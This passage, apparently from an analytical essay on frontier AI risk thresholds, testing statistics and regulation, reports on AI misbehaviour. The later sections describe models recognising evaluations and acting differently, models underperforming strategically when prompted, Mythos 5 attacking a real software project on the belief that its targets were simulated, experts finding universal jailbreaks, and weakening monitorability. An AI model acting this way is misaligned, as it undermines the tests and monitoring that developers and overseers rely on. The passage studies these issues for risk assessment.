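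Some thresholds are even further from a test score. Anthropic considers its research threshold met if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. A day earlier, it had concluded that its newest released model had not reached the threshold. It based the November 10 decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The outside evaluator METR had calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the company's August figures, just below the threshold of 2. A forecast is a sensible basis for an early decision, but relying on one gives up the main advantage of this reading, which is that people can measure ability instead of estimating the future.

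### Cost and competitors

None of the three frameworks has a rule allowing a developer to skip a test because it costs more than the expected harm it would prevent. Similar trade-offs appear less directly. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time for thorough testing. Anthropic must also explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which is a form of cost-benefit analysis. OpenAI uses outside testers when they are "available and feasible", and its committee tries to recommend measures that disrupt the company as little as possible.

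Google gives proportionality the most weight, calling it "central" to its judgment of whether a safeguard has reduced a risk enough. It wants safeguards to fit the expected impact of the risk and to balance safety with innovation. For a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends a moderate level of protection against theft, partly because it thinks stronger protection would hold back innovation more than the danger warrants.

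All three companies also take account of what their competitors do:

- Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety argument, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It makes a related promise for the case where all such competitors have strong safety measures. Otherwise it may argue that its models add little to risks that already exist. If that argument plays a major role, the board and an independent trust must approve the risk report.
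- OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must confirm this rigorously, find that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.
- Google counts the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Its rules for that decision attach no conditions like OpenAI's.

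These rules mainly concern safeguards and release, but they also affect how much a test is worth. If the developer in the example would release its model anyway because a competitor's equally capable model was already available, package C could not prevent any harm.

A reasonable argument for such exceptions is that if anyone can already download a model with a dangerous ability, a company that withholds its own protects few people. But every developer can make the same argument. If ten companies each release a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is about 1 in 1,000. Each company can correctly say that the other nine cause most of the risk, but a regulator has to consider the total.

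### How the Code of Practice scales the effort

The EU's Code combines thresholds with estimates of risk. Its principle of proportionality, in recital (c), ties the "degree of scrutiny", particularly the level of detail in documents and reports, to the systemic risk at each point in a model's life. Developers need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. The recital does not mention the cost of a test.

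In recital (a), the European Commission expects developers to use at least the best available methods in many cases, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Less advanced tests can therefore be enough for a weak model, but not for the example model, because a score just below the threshold does not conclusively rule out the risk.

Under Measure 1.2, developers run lighter tests, such as automated question sets, at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of computing used in training, or the moment when the model gains access to new tools or users. If the results are worrying, developers must broaden or deepen the assessment, or start a full one. Either way, they must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

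The full assessment ends in a decision on whether the risks are acceptable. For this decision, Measure 4.1 requires developers to define risk tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, refer to what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Developers may add other measures, including estimates of risk. They may replace the tiers with another system only if tiers do not suit the risk, and never for the four risks that every developer must assess.

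Developers must then apply a safety margin, a gap between the measured result and the limit. The margin must allow for the model improving after the test, the testers failing to draw out its full ability, and the safeguards failing. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to deal with them before going ahead. Neither measure exempts a developer whose competitors are less careful.

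Measure 3.4 reintroduces probability by requiring developers to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be given in figures or as a word such as "moderate". A developer can therefore comply without deciding whether a harm's probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and the tier will usually affect the decision more than the estimate does.

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires enough time to design, run and analyse the tests, and gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. A four-week delay to a model that would earn €1 billion a year would postpone about €77 million of revenue, several times the price of package C. A developer can avoid much of the delay by testing while it prepares the launch.

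Under Appendix 3.5, a developer that goes ahead without outside evaluators because it found none must treat the missing tests as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In effect, it needs a wider safety margin. After release, Measure 3.5 requires the developer to give independent researchers free access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

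The most important reduction in testing requirements is in Appendix 2, which covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must already have gone through a full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must know it well and have no reason to doubt its safety. The new model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm, if it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and if no known difference between the two models would foreseeably increase the risk. The developer then doesn't need outside evaluators to assess the new model for that risk, before or after release.

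The argument for proportionality is most convincing in the case of a slightly cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already examined. Such a version probably doesn't need another €15 million of tests, however likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, after the governor had vetoed the stricter SB 1047. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

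The definition sets a minimum size for the loss but no minimum probability. "Material" could mean a probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The example's smaller loss of €100 billion is about a hundred times the financial limit, so only its probability would be in dispute.

The company frameworks set much higher thresholds. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic ties its threshold for new biological weapons to events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under the California law but meet neither company's threshold. Partly for this reason, the companies handle the legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers harmful manipulation, a risk that the company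 removed from its main framework in 2025.

California's SB 53 lets developers set their own capability thresholds. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds, and then follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes voluntary commitments legally enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to commit to less. A developer that commits to an uplift study before every release can break the law by skipping one, but skipping it would probably be legal if the developer had committed only to "appropriate testing."

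New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, much as they do in negligence cases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended version, which applies from January 2027, drops the prohibition and largely follows California's definitions and reliance on published frameworks.

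### The example model and its safety margin

Suppose the developer's threshold is solving 50% of a set of 100 difficult tasks, and the model solved 46% in package A. With a safety margin of 3 points, the developer may stop testing after spending €0.2 million, but with a margin of 10 points it has to treat the model as possibly over the threshold and run package B.

Part of the margin must cover chance. A model that can solve half of all such tasks would score 46% or lower on a set of 100 about one time in four. With 1,000 tasks, it would do so less than one time in a hundred. A larger question set reduces this source of error but does not correct for weak elicitation. If better tools would raise the score to 58%, a measurement of 46% is 12 points too low, however many tasks the set contains.

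A 3-point margin is too small to cover even chance variation, so the developer should run package B. If better elicitation raises the score only to 47%, the developer has some evidence that the first test missed little of the model's ability, and can reduce the part of the margin that allows for missed ability. If the score rises to 58%, the model has crossed the threshold and the developer should turn to safeguards. Package C would then help the developer decide how strong the safeguards need to be, but would not be needed to justify them. The case for package C is clearest when the result still leaves the answer in doubt, because an uplift study can show whether the model's ability makes a practical difference to people.

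On this reading, a developer runs the same tests whether the possible loss is €100 billion or €10 trillion, because its score, the threshold and the margin don't change. The rule is easy to apply because it ignores the size of the loss, but that is also the most serious objection to it.

### The judgment hidden in a threshold

Someone had to choose 50% as the right level and 10 points as a sufficient margin, and those choices make sense only given how likely and how large the harm is.

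Suppose, as before, that a model with the dangerous ability has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a €100 billion catastrophe, and that safeguards costing €8 million would prevent 80% of the loss. For a model that has the ability, the safeguards prevent an expected loss of €80 million, so they are worth buying whenever there is more than a 10% chance that the model is over the threshold. If the catastrophe would cost €10 trillion, a chance above 0.1% is enough.

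These chances determine how far below the threshold a model should score. On a set of 100 tasks, random variation gives the score a standard error of about 5 points. If that were the only source of error, and the testers had no other evidence about the model, a score about 6 points below the threshold would leave a 10% chance that the model is over it, and a score about 15 points below would leave a 0.1% chance. The margin for the larger loss should therefore be more than twice the margin for the smaller one. A developer that uses the same margin for both is making an unstated judgment about the loss.

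Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit focused on the risk of human extinction from AI, argued in 2025 that company frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. A plan to continue development until tests reveal danger assumes that they will reveal it in time. Under Google's rule, for example, a model below every threshold poses an acceptable risk because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. The rule is sound if the tests are right and the list of thresholds is complete. Google's alert thresholds reduce the concern about test errors but not the concern that the list is incomplete.

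The best reply comes from Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, in a 2024 paper on risk thresholds for frontier AI. A risk threshold is a direct limit on how much risk is acceptable. For example, a model might not be allowed to add more than a given number of percentage points to the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably. They recommend that companies set a risk threshold first, use it to help set their capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

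This division of labour keeps most of the advantages of measurement. Experts still have to argue about probability, but only once, when they set the threshold, rather than under pressure before each launch. They can also publish their reasoning. Koessler and her colleagues thought that regulators ultimately had the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. Anderljung later helped to lead the drafting of the Code, which requires developers to explain why their tiers keep the risk acceptable but lets them decide what level is acceptable.

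### Small increases that add up

The exemption for similar models could also let several generations pass without an outside evaluation. Appendix 2 lets developers disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk. An exempt model still goes through its developer's own assessment, so it can become the reference for the next one. Suppose the threshold is a 50% score on a benchmark, the first reference model scores 40%, and each new model scores 2 points more than the last. Each increase looks minor, but the fifth new model reaches the threshold.

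The Code has some protection against this. Its tiers are fixed levels, so a series of small steps will eventually reach one. Developers must also allow for uncertainty when they compare two models. But outside evaluators are most useful shortly before a model reaches a tier, when the developer's own tests are most likely to be misleading.

A simple remedy is to measure every step from the same starting point. Google compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so four increases of 2 points count as an increase of 8. For the Code, the starting point could be the last model that outside evaluators examined. The AI Office could adopt that interpretation with little extra burden on developers, since it would add an outside evaluation only when the total increase had become substantial.

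### Developers who set their own limits

A developer that crosses its own threshold may have to delay a launch and pay for expensive safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 at about 20%. Developers therefore have a reason to set thresholds high, interpret close results in their own favor, or change the rules when a model approaches a threshold.

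Companies have often changed their rules. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It also revised its threshold for AI research in April and July 2026, a few months before announcing that it had met that threshold. OpenAI began rewriting its framework just as a model approached the highest level.

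Companies can revise their thresholds in good faith. Anthropic's original threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own would have triggered safeguards that the company later considered unnecessary at that level of ability. Its July change settled how to treat a case where AI was speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing, which the earlier wording had left unclear. Even under the revised rule, the company declared the threshold met, which was an unwelcome result for it. A company forbidden to correct its thresholds would be stuck with whatever it believed in 2023, and might respond by writing vaguer ones.

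Timing and reasons help distinguish a correction from an evasion. A change is more credible if the developer makes it before learning its next model's score and bases it on new evidence about how harm could occur. It is less credible if the main reason is that the old rule had become hard to meet. In the example, a developer that raised its threshold from 50% to 55% the week after package A would need a strong justification.

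When a developer that follows the Code makes such a change, it must record how and why its framework changed and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. California requires large developers to publish a material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. Neither requires approval before the new limit takes effect.

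## What testing can show about very rare events

Wherever developers set their limits, they rely on tests to find out whether a model has reached them. For a harm that has never happened, more testing may not add much knowledge. If it adds little, an expensive set of tests will seldom be worth its price on the cost-benefit reading, and a developer who follows the precautionary advice to test until confidence is adequate may never be able to stop.

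Testers can repeat a small test, such as a request for dangerous help, and count how often the model gives a harmful answer, but a developer cannot release the same model 30,000 times to count how often a disaster follows.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers run n trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the testers can rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, this happens when n × p is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

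**highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean trials**

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a system that completes n trials without a failure probably has a failure rate below 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is probably below 1 in a million, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

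Even a failure rate of one in a million can be too high for a popular model. If people use it 100 million times, it will fail about 100 times. The next table shows how many trials without a failure the developer would need for stricter goals.

| Goal over 100 million uses | Failure rate needed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 100 expected failures | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
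| No more than 1 expected failure | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| No more than a 5% chance of any failure | 1 in 2 billion | 6 billion |

Runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $1.84 each, so 300 million runs would cost about $550 million. Short questions are much cheaper, but they reveal less about what an agent would do over several hours.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the number of uses by the failure rate. It treats the result as a first approximation because the calculation assumes that uses are independent and conditions stay fixed. The total also depends on what testers count as a failure. The paper compares a strict definition, which counts only harmful answers, with broader ones that also count any failure to refuse and gibberish.

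Few harmful answers would lead to a catastrophe, but if each of the 100 failures had a 1 in a million chance of doing so, the total chance would be 1 in 10,000, the central estimate in the example. Three million trials without a failure would therefore be compatible with the risk that worries the developer.

### The same limit in aircraft software

This problem predates frontier models. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. Aviation authorities want failures that could crash an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take about 34 years.

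Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that if engineers start with no useful opinion about a system and it runs for some period without failing, it has only an even chance of running for another period of the same length without failing. By the same reasoning, a model that had completed 3 million trials without a failure would have about a 3% chance of completing its next 100 million uses without one.

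Butler and Finelli also examined a popular way around the limit, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and a computer compares their answers. If the versions failed independently, engineers could multiply their failure rates to get a tiny combined rate. But experiments had shown that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the multiplication wasn't justified. A developer that stacks several safeguards on a model and multiplies their failure rates is also assuming that they fail independently.

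These researchers argued that test hours alone could not show that software was safe enough to fly, but none claimed that such safety was impossible.

### What a clean result does to the estimate

A developer usually has some idea of the risk before testing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the effect of a clean result:

**new odds of danger = old odds × share of dangerous cases the tests miss**

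The formula assumes that safe models always pass. In the example, packages A and B together miss half of dangerous cases, so clean results on both halve the risk. Clean results on all three packages still leave 30% of the original risk, or about 1 in 33,000.

Getting to 1 in a million would take tests that miss only 1% of dangerous cases. Seven independent tests that each caught half of those cases would be enough, because together they would miss 1 in 128. But tests often share a weakness. If all seven relied on the same poor elicitation, a dangerous model that got past one would probably get past the others, and most of the money spent on the extra tests would be wasted.

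Researchers would also have to show that the tests miss only 1% of dangers. The rule of three applies here too, so they would need to plant dangers in about 300 models and catch every one.

An alarm is far more informative than a pass. If packages A and B together wrongly flag 1% of safe models, an alarm raises the estimated risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. The alarm is still probably false, but the estimate is 50 times higher, whereas a pass would only have halved it. This is a good reason to run the tests even when a pass would reassure nobody, though a pass doesn't prove that a model is safe.

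### Forecasting from a small sample

An ordinary test records whether the model gave a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to learn more from each test by measuring how likely a question was to produce a harmful answer, even when the model refused. They called this chance the question's elicitation probability. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a question it refuses 9,999 times may still get a harmful answer on the next attempt.

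Most of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of questions will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises predictably as the set grows. Suppose the worst of 100 questions elicits the harmful behavior once in 10⁶ attempts and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 10,000 will elicit the behavior about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. In practice, the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it.

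Tests of the method covered requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, and used up to 1,000 questions to predict the worst result among as many as 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure, but the misses were large enough that the average error was a factor of about 50. When 900 questions were used to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole sample.

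Most of these trials measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic trial, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for useful instructions. Three quarters of the time, they correctly predicted whether the worst question would succeed on more than half of attempts. They also had some success forecasting power-seeking choices, but only on multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does when it has more freedom.

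The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times the size of the test set. Going from 1,000 questions to 100 million uses would mean extending them to 100,000 times its size. Jones and colleagues expected the method to work that far out but couldn't check, because producing the true answer for comparison would cost too much.

Later researchers have reduced the number of samples needed to estimate how likely a model is to answer a given question harmfully. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to alter a model's internal signals to make an unsafe twin that often gives harmful answers. The researchers collect the twin's answers and weight each one according to how likely the original model would have been to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary testing would need about 30,000 trials without a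 harmful answer to rule out a probability that high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, and finds that treating a model's internal signals as independent when they are only uncorrelated mostly leads to estimates that are too high.

There is a trade-off between finding a rare failure and knowing how rare it is. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's method of simulating ordinary use estimates how often failures occur but becomes less precise when they are very rare. Researchers who search deliberately for failures can find extreme ones, but then don't know how often users would run into them.

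A danger is harder to forecast when it differs in kind from everything in the sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) works through the mathematics. Suppose one use in a million triggers a separate kind of failure. A test of 1,000 uses has about a 0.1% chance of including one, while 100 million real uses will include about 100. The line fitted to the test results describes only the usual failures, so extending it does not predict the rare kind. More data of the same sort will not help until the sample is large enough to include the rare case.

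### Attackers don't sample at random

All these calculations treat uses as random draws, but an attacker tries one approach after another, keeps what works and may share it. If one prompt in a million defeats a model's safeguards, an ordinary user may never come across it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, on the institute's findings of December 2025, says that expert testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement. Hours of expert work will put off many attackers. For the rest, the time needed is a better measure of protection than any failure rate, because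 it describes the effort a determined person would have to make.

Accidental failures can cluster too. Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious.

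Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, and three in 141,000 is about 1 in 47,000. Neither rate is much use for predicting future incidents, because all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The chance of another incident depended far more on whether someone repeated that mistake than on the number of transcripts.

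Testers may also fail to find the limit of what a model can do. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

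A model could also deliberately underperform on tests. The law firm CMS reports in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) that the UK institute found models could sometimes underperform strategically when researchers prompted them to, but had no evidence at that time of models trying to do so unprompted.

### Models that notice they are being tested

Unlike a crash-test car, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

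A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 looked for a connection between the two. Investigators read the model's internal signals, and a judge scored each transcript on whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of transcripts met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic published little about the size or direction of the effect.

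The missing number makes a large difference. Suppose the danger in the example is a tendency to sabotage, and packages A, B and C would catch 70% of models that have it. If noticing the test never changes what a model does, a clean result lowers the risk to 1 in 33,000. If a dangerous model behaved well in 96% of tests because it noticed them, the packages would catch fewer than 3% of such models, and a clean result would leave the risk almost unchanged, at about 1 in 10,300. Without better evidence, an evaluator cannot tell where the risk lies between those two figures.

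Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A developer therefore shouldn't dismiss a bad result because the model suspected a test, though the same suspicion is a good reason to give a pass less weight.

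### METR's review of a "low" rating

Anthropic's rating of its own models shows that these doubts matter in practice. In August 2026 the company gave a rating of "low" to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, as part of its case, that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Four arguments support this. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each make it "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of the actual training process each make it "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can reasonably support a strong conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. However,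 models' awareness that they are being tested could weaken at least two of these arguments at once, since much of what a company knows about its earlier models also comes from tests. Anthropic lists among the limitations that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

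The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Their reasoning is still useful because they assess the conclusion, which is probably correct, separately from the evidence offered for it. If the risk was low mostly because the models could not do enough damage, the same tests would be much less reassuring about the next, more capable model.

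Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds that outsiders can hardly tell whether a model does well on alignment benchmarks only because it was trained to.

### When the safety argument itself is wrong

A developer could combine test results, forecasts and expert opinion and calculate that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a figure at face value. It is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has another part:

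**chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)**

If a safety argument puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total chance of disaster is just over 1 in a million. That is about a thousand times the calculated figure. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a harsh assumption. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

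Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists calculated that its chance of producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far larger than the risk they had calculated. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found an actual gap. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. They repaired the gap and put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, so this mistake turned out to be harmless.

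When a calculated risk is already close to zero, nearly every error that matters would raise it, because there is almost no room below it. For ordinary risks, an error could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They say there is no plausible way for a pencil to end the world, so the tiny risk of dropping it is balanced by an equally tiny risk of not dropping it. They also apply the argument to their own method and conclude that, even if it has a 90% chance of being wrong, a calculated risk of 1 in a billion should rise to about 1 in 10 million.

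In the example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the safety argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk goes back to 1 in 10,000.

| Risk the developer calculates | Risk after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 1 in 33,000 | About 1 in 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 170,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 200,000 |

The correction barely affects the modest claim that packages A, B and C support, but it matters a great deal for a developer that claims a risk of 1 in a billion. More testing within the same argument cannot bring the estimated risk below 1 in 200,000. To get a lower estimate, the developer must find independent support for the argument or reduce the damage that would follow if it were wrong.

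Ord and colleagues admired how physicists had done this for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, a later and more powerful machine, where a disaster would require several fallible arguments all to fail. Several theories implied that any such black hole would quickly evaporate. If they were wrong, it would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would long ago have trapped charged black holes made by cosmic rays, without being destroyed. If that was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars showed that a dangerous black hole could not grow quickly.

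### Showing that the model lacks the ability

The most useful alternative to counting rare failures is to show that the model cannot do what the harm requires. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, call this an inability argument. It is part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their sketch, the developer must show that the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million per year. By the rule of three, that would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. Testers can find out much sooner whether the model crosses the "red lines" that experts have set for the necessary abilities.

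Ability is easier to measure because a model that has it will show it more often than once in a million attempts. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has only about a 4% chance of failing 30 attempts in a row. The capability-threshold reading therefore makes better use of a test budget than a long search for rare failures, provided the testers elicit the model's full ability and know which abilities matter.

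The argument also holds for only a short time. Buhl and colleagues have the developer add to the usual safety margin an allowance for some further training and a year of expected gains from better tools and prompts. Once that allowance is used up, the developer must prepare a new safety case. For the most capable models, that point may already be near. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had extensive access to private data, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

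### Breaking the risk into parts

When a model has a dangerous ability, a developer can still study the steps between that ability and the harm. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace call this probabilistic risk assessment. They list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each step, and multiply the probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method by having assessors estimate in broad bands, often an order of magnitude wide, and record the assumptions behind each estimate.

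In the example, the experts agree that there is a 10% chance that the model has the ability. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a serious attacker tries to use it, a 20% chance that the attacker gets past the safeguards, and a 5% chance that the attack then succeeds. Multiplying these figures gives the central estimate of 1 in 10,000. If each of the last three were just under five times higher, the result would be 1 in 100, the most worried expert's figure. Fairly ordinary disagreements about each step can therefore explain a hundredfold disagreement about the total.

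The method shows where more evidence would help, though it does not settle such disagreements. For instance, a red team can test the safeguards, because a failure rate of 20% is high enough to measure. If 300 varied attempts to bypass the safeguards all failed, the rate would probably be below 1% for attackers like the testers. Replacing the 20% with 1% would make the overall risk 20 times smaller, a far larger reduction than a clean result on all three packages would give.

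That figure would hold only if real attackers were no more skilled or patient than the red team. Testers should also attack all the safeguards together. Two filters that each stop 90% of attacks would together stop 99% if they failed independently, but only 90% if the same attacks got past both.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits AI less well than it suits power stations. Engineers can divide a power station into pumps and valves with known failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts. A model may also cause harm by a route that the assessors never listed, and the total counts the risk from that route as zero.

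### Watching the model after release

Real use provides far more trials than any laboratory could run, and the users choose the questions. It can also reveal a bad risk estimate before a disaster happens. Ord and colleagues suggest checking risk calculations against smaller, more common accidents. If a developer's calculation implies 10 minor incidents a year and 100 occur, its estimate for major ones is probably wrong too.

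Monitoring works only if someone notices when it fails. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed that a gap in one of its automated filters for chemical and biological risks had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Supervising agents is also becoming harder. Developers often use one model to check another's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties these checks depend on are weakening, some faster than expected.

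A developer that relies on monitoring can justify somewhat less testing before release if early failures are likely to be small and it can withdraw the model quickly. This justification doesn't apply if the first serious failure could be catastrophic, or if the developer has published the model's weights, because it cannot recall copies that other people are running.

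## How much weight a small chance of an enormous loss should get

Testing leaves the chance of a catastrophe very uncertain, so a developer also has to decide how much weight to give a small chance. The simplest rule is expected value. In the example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing €100 billion and a 1 in a million chance of losing €10 trillion both have an expected loss of €10 million. On the cost-benefit reading, the developer would buy only package A in both cases.

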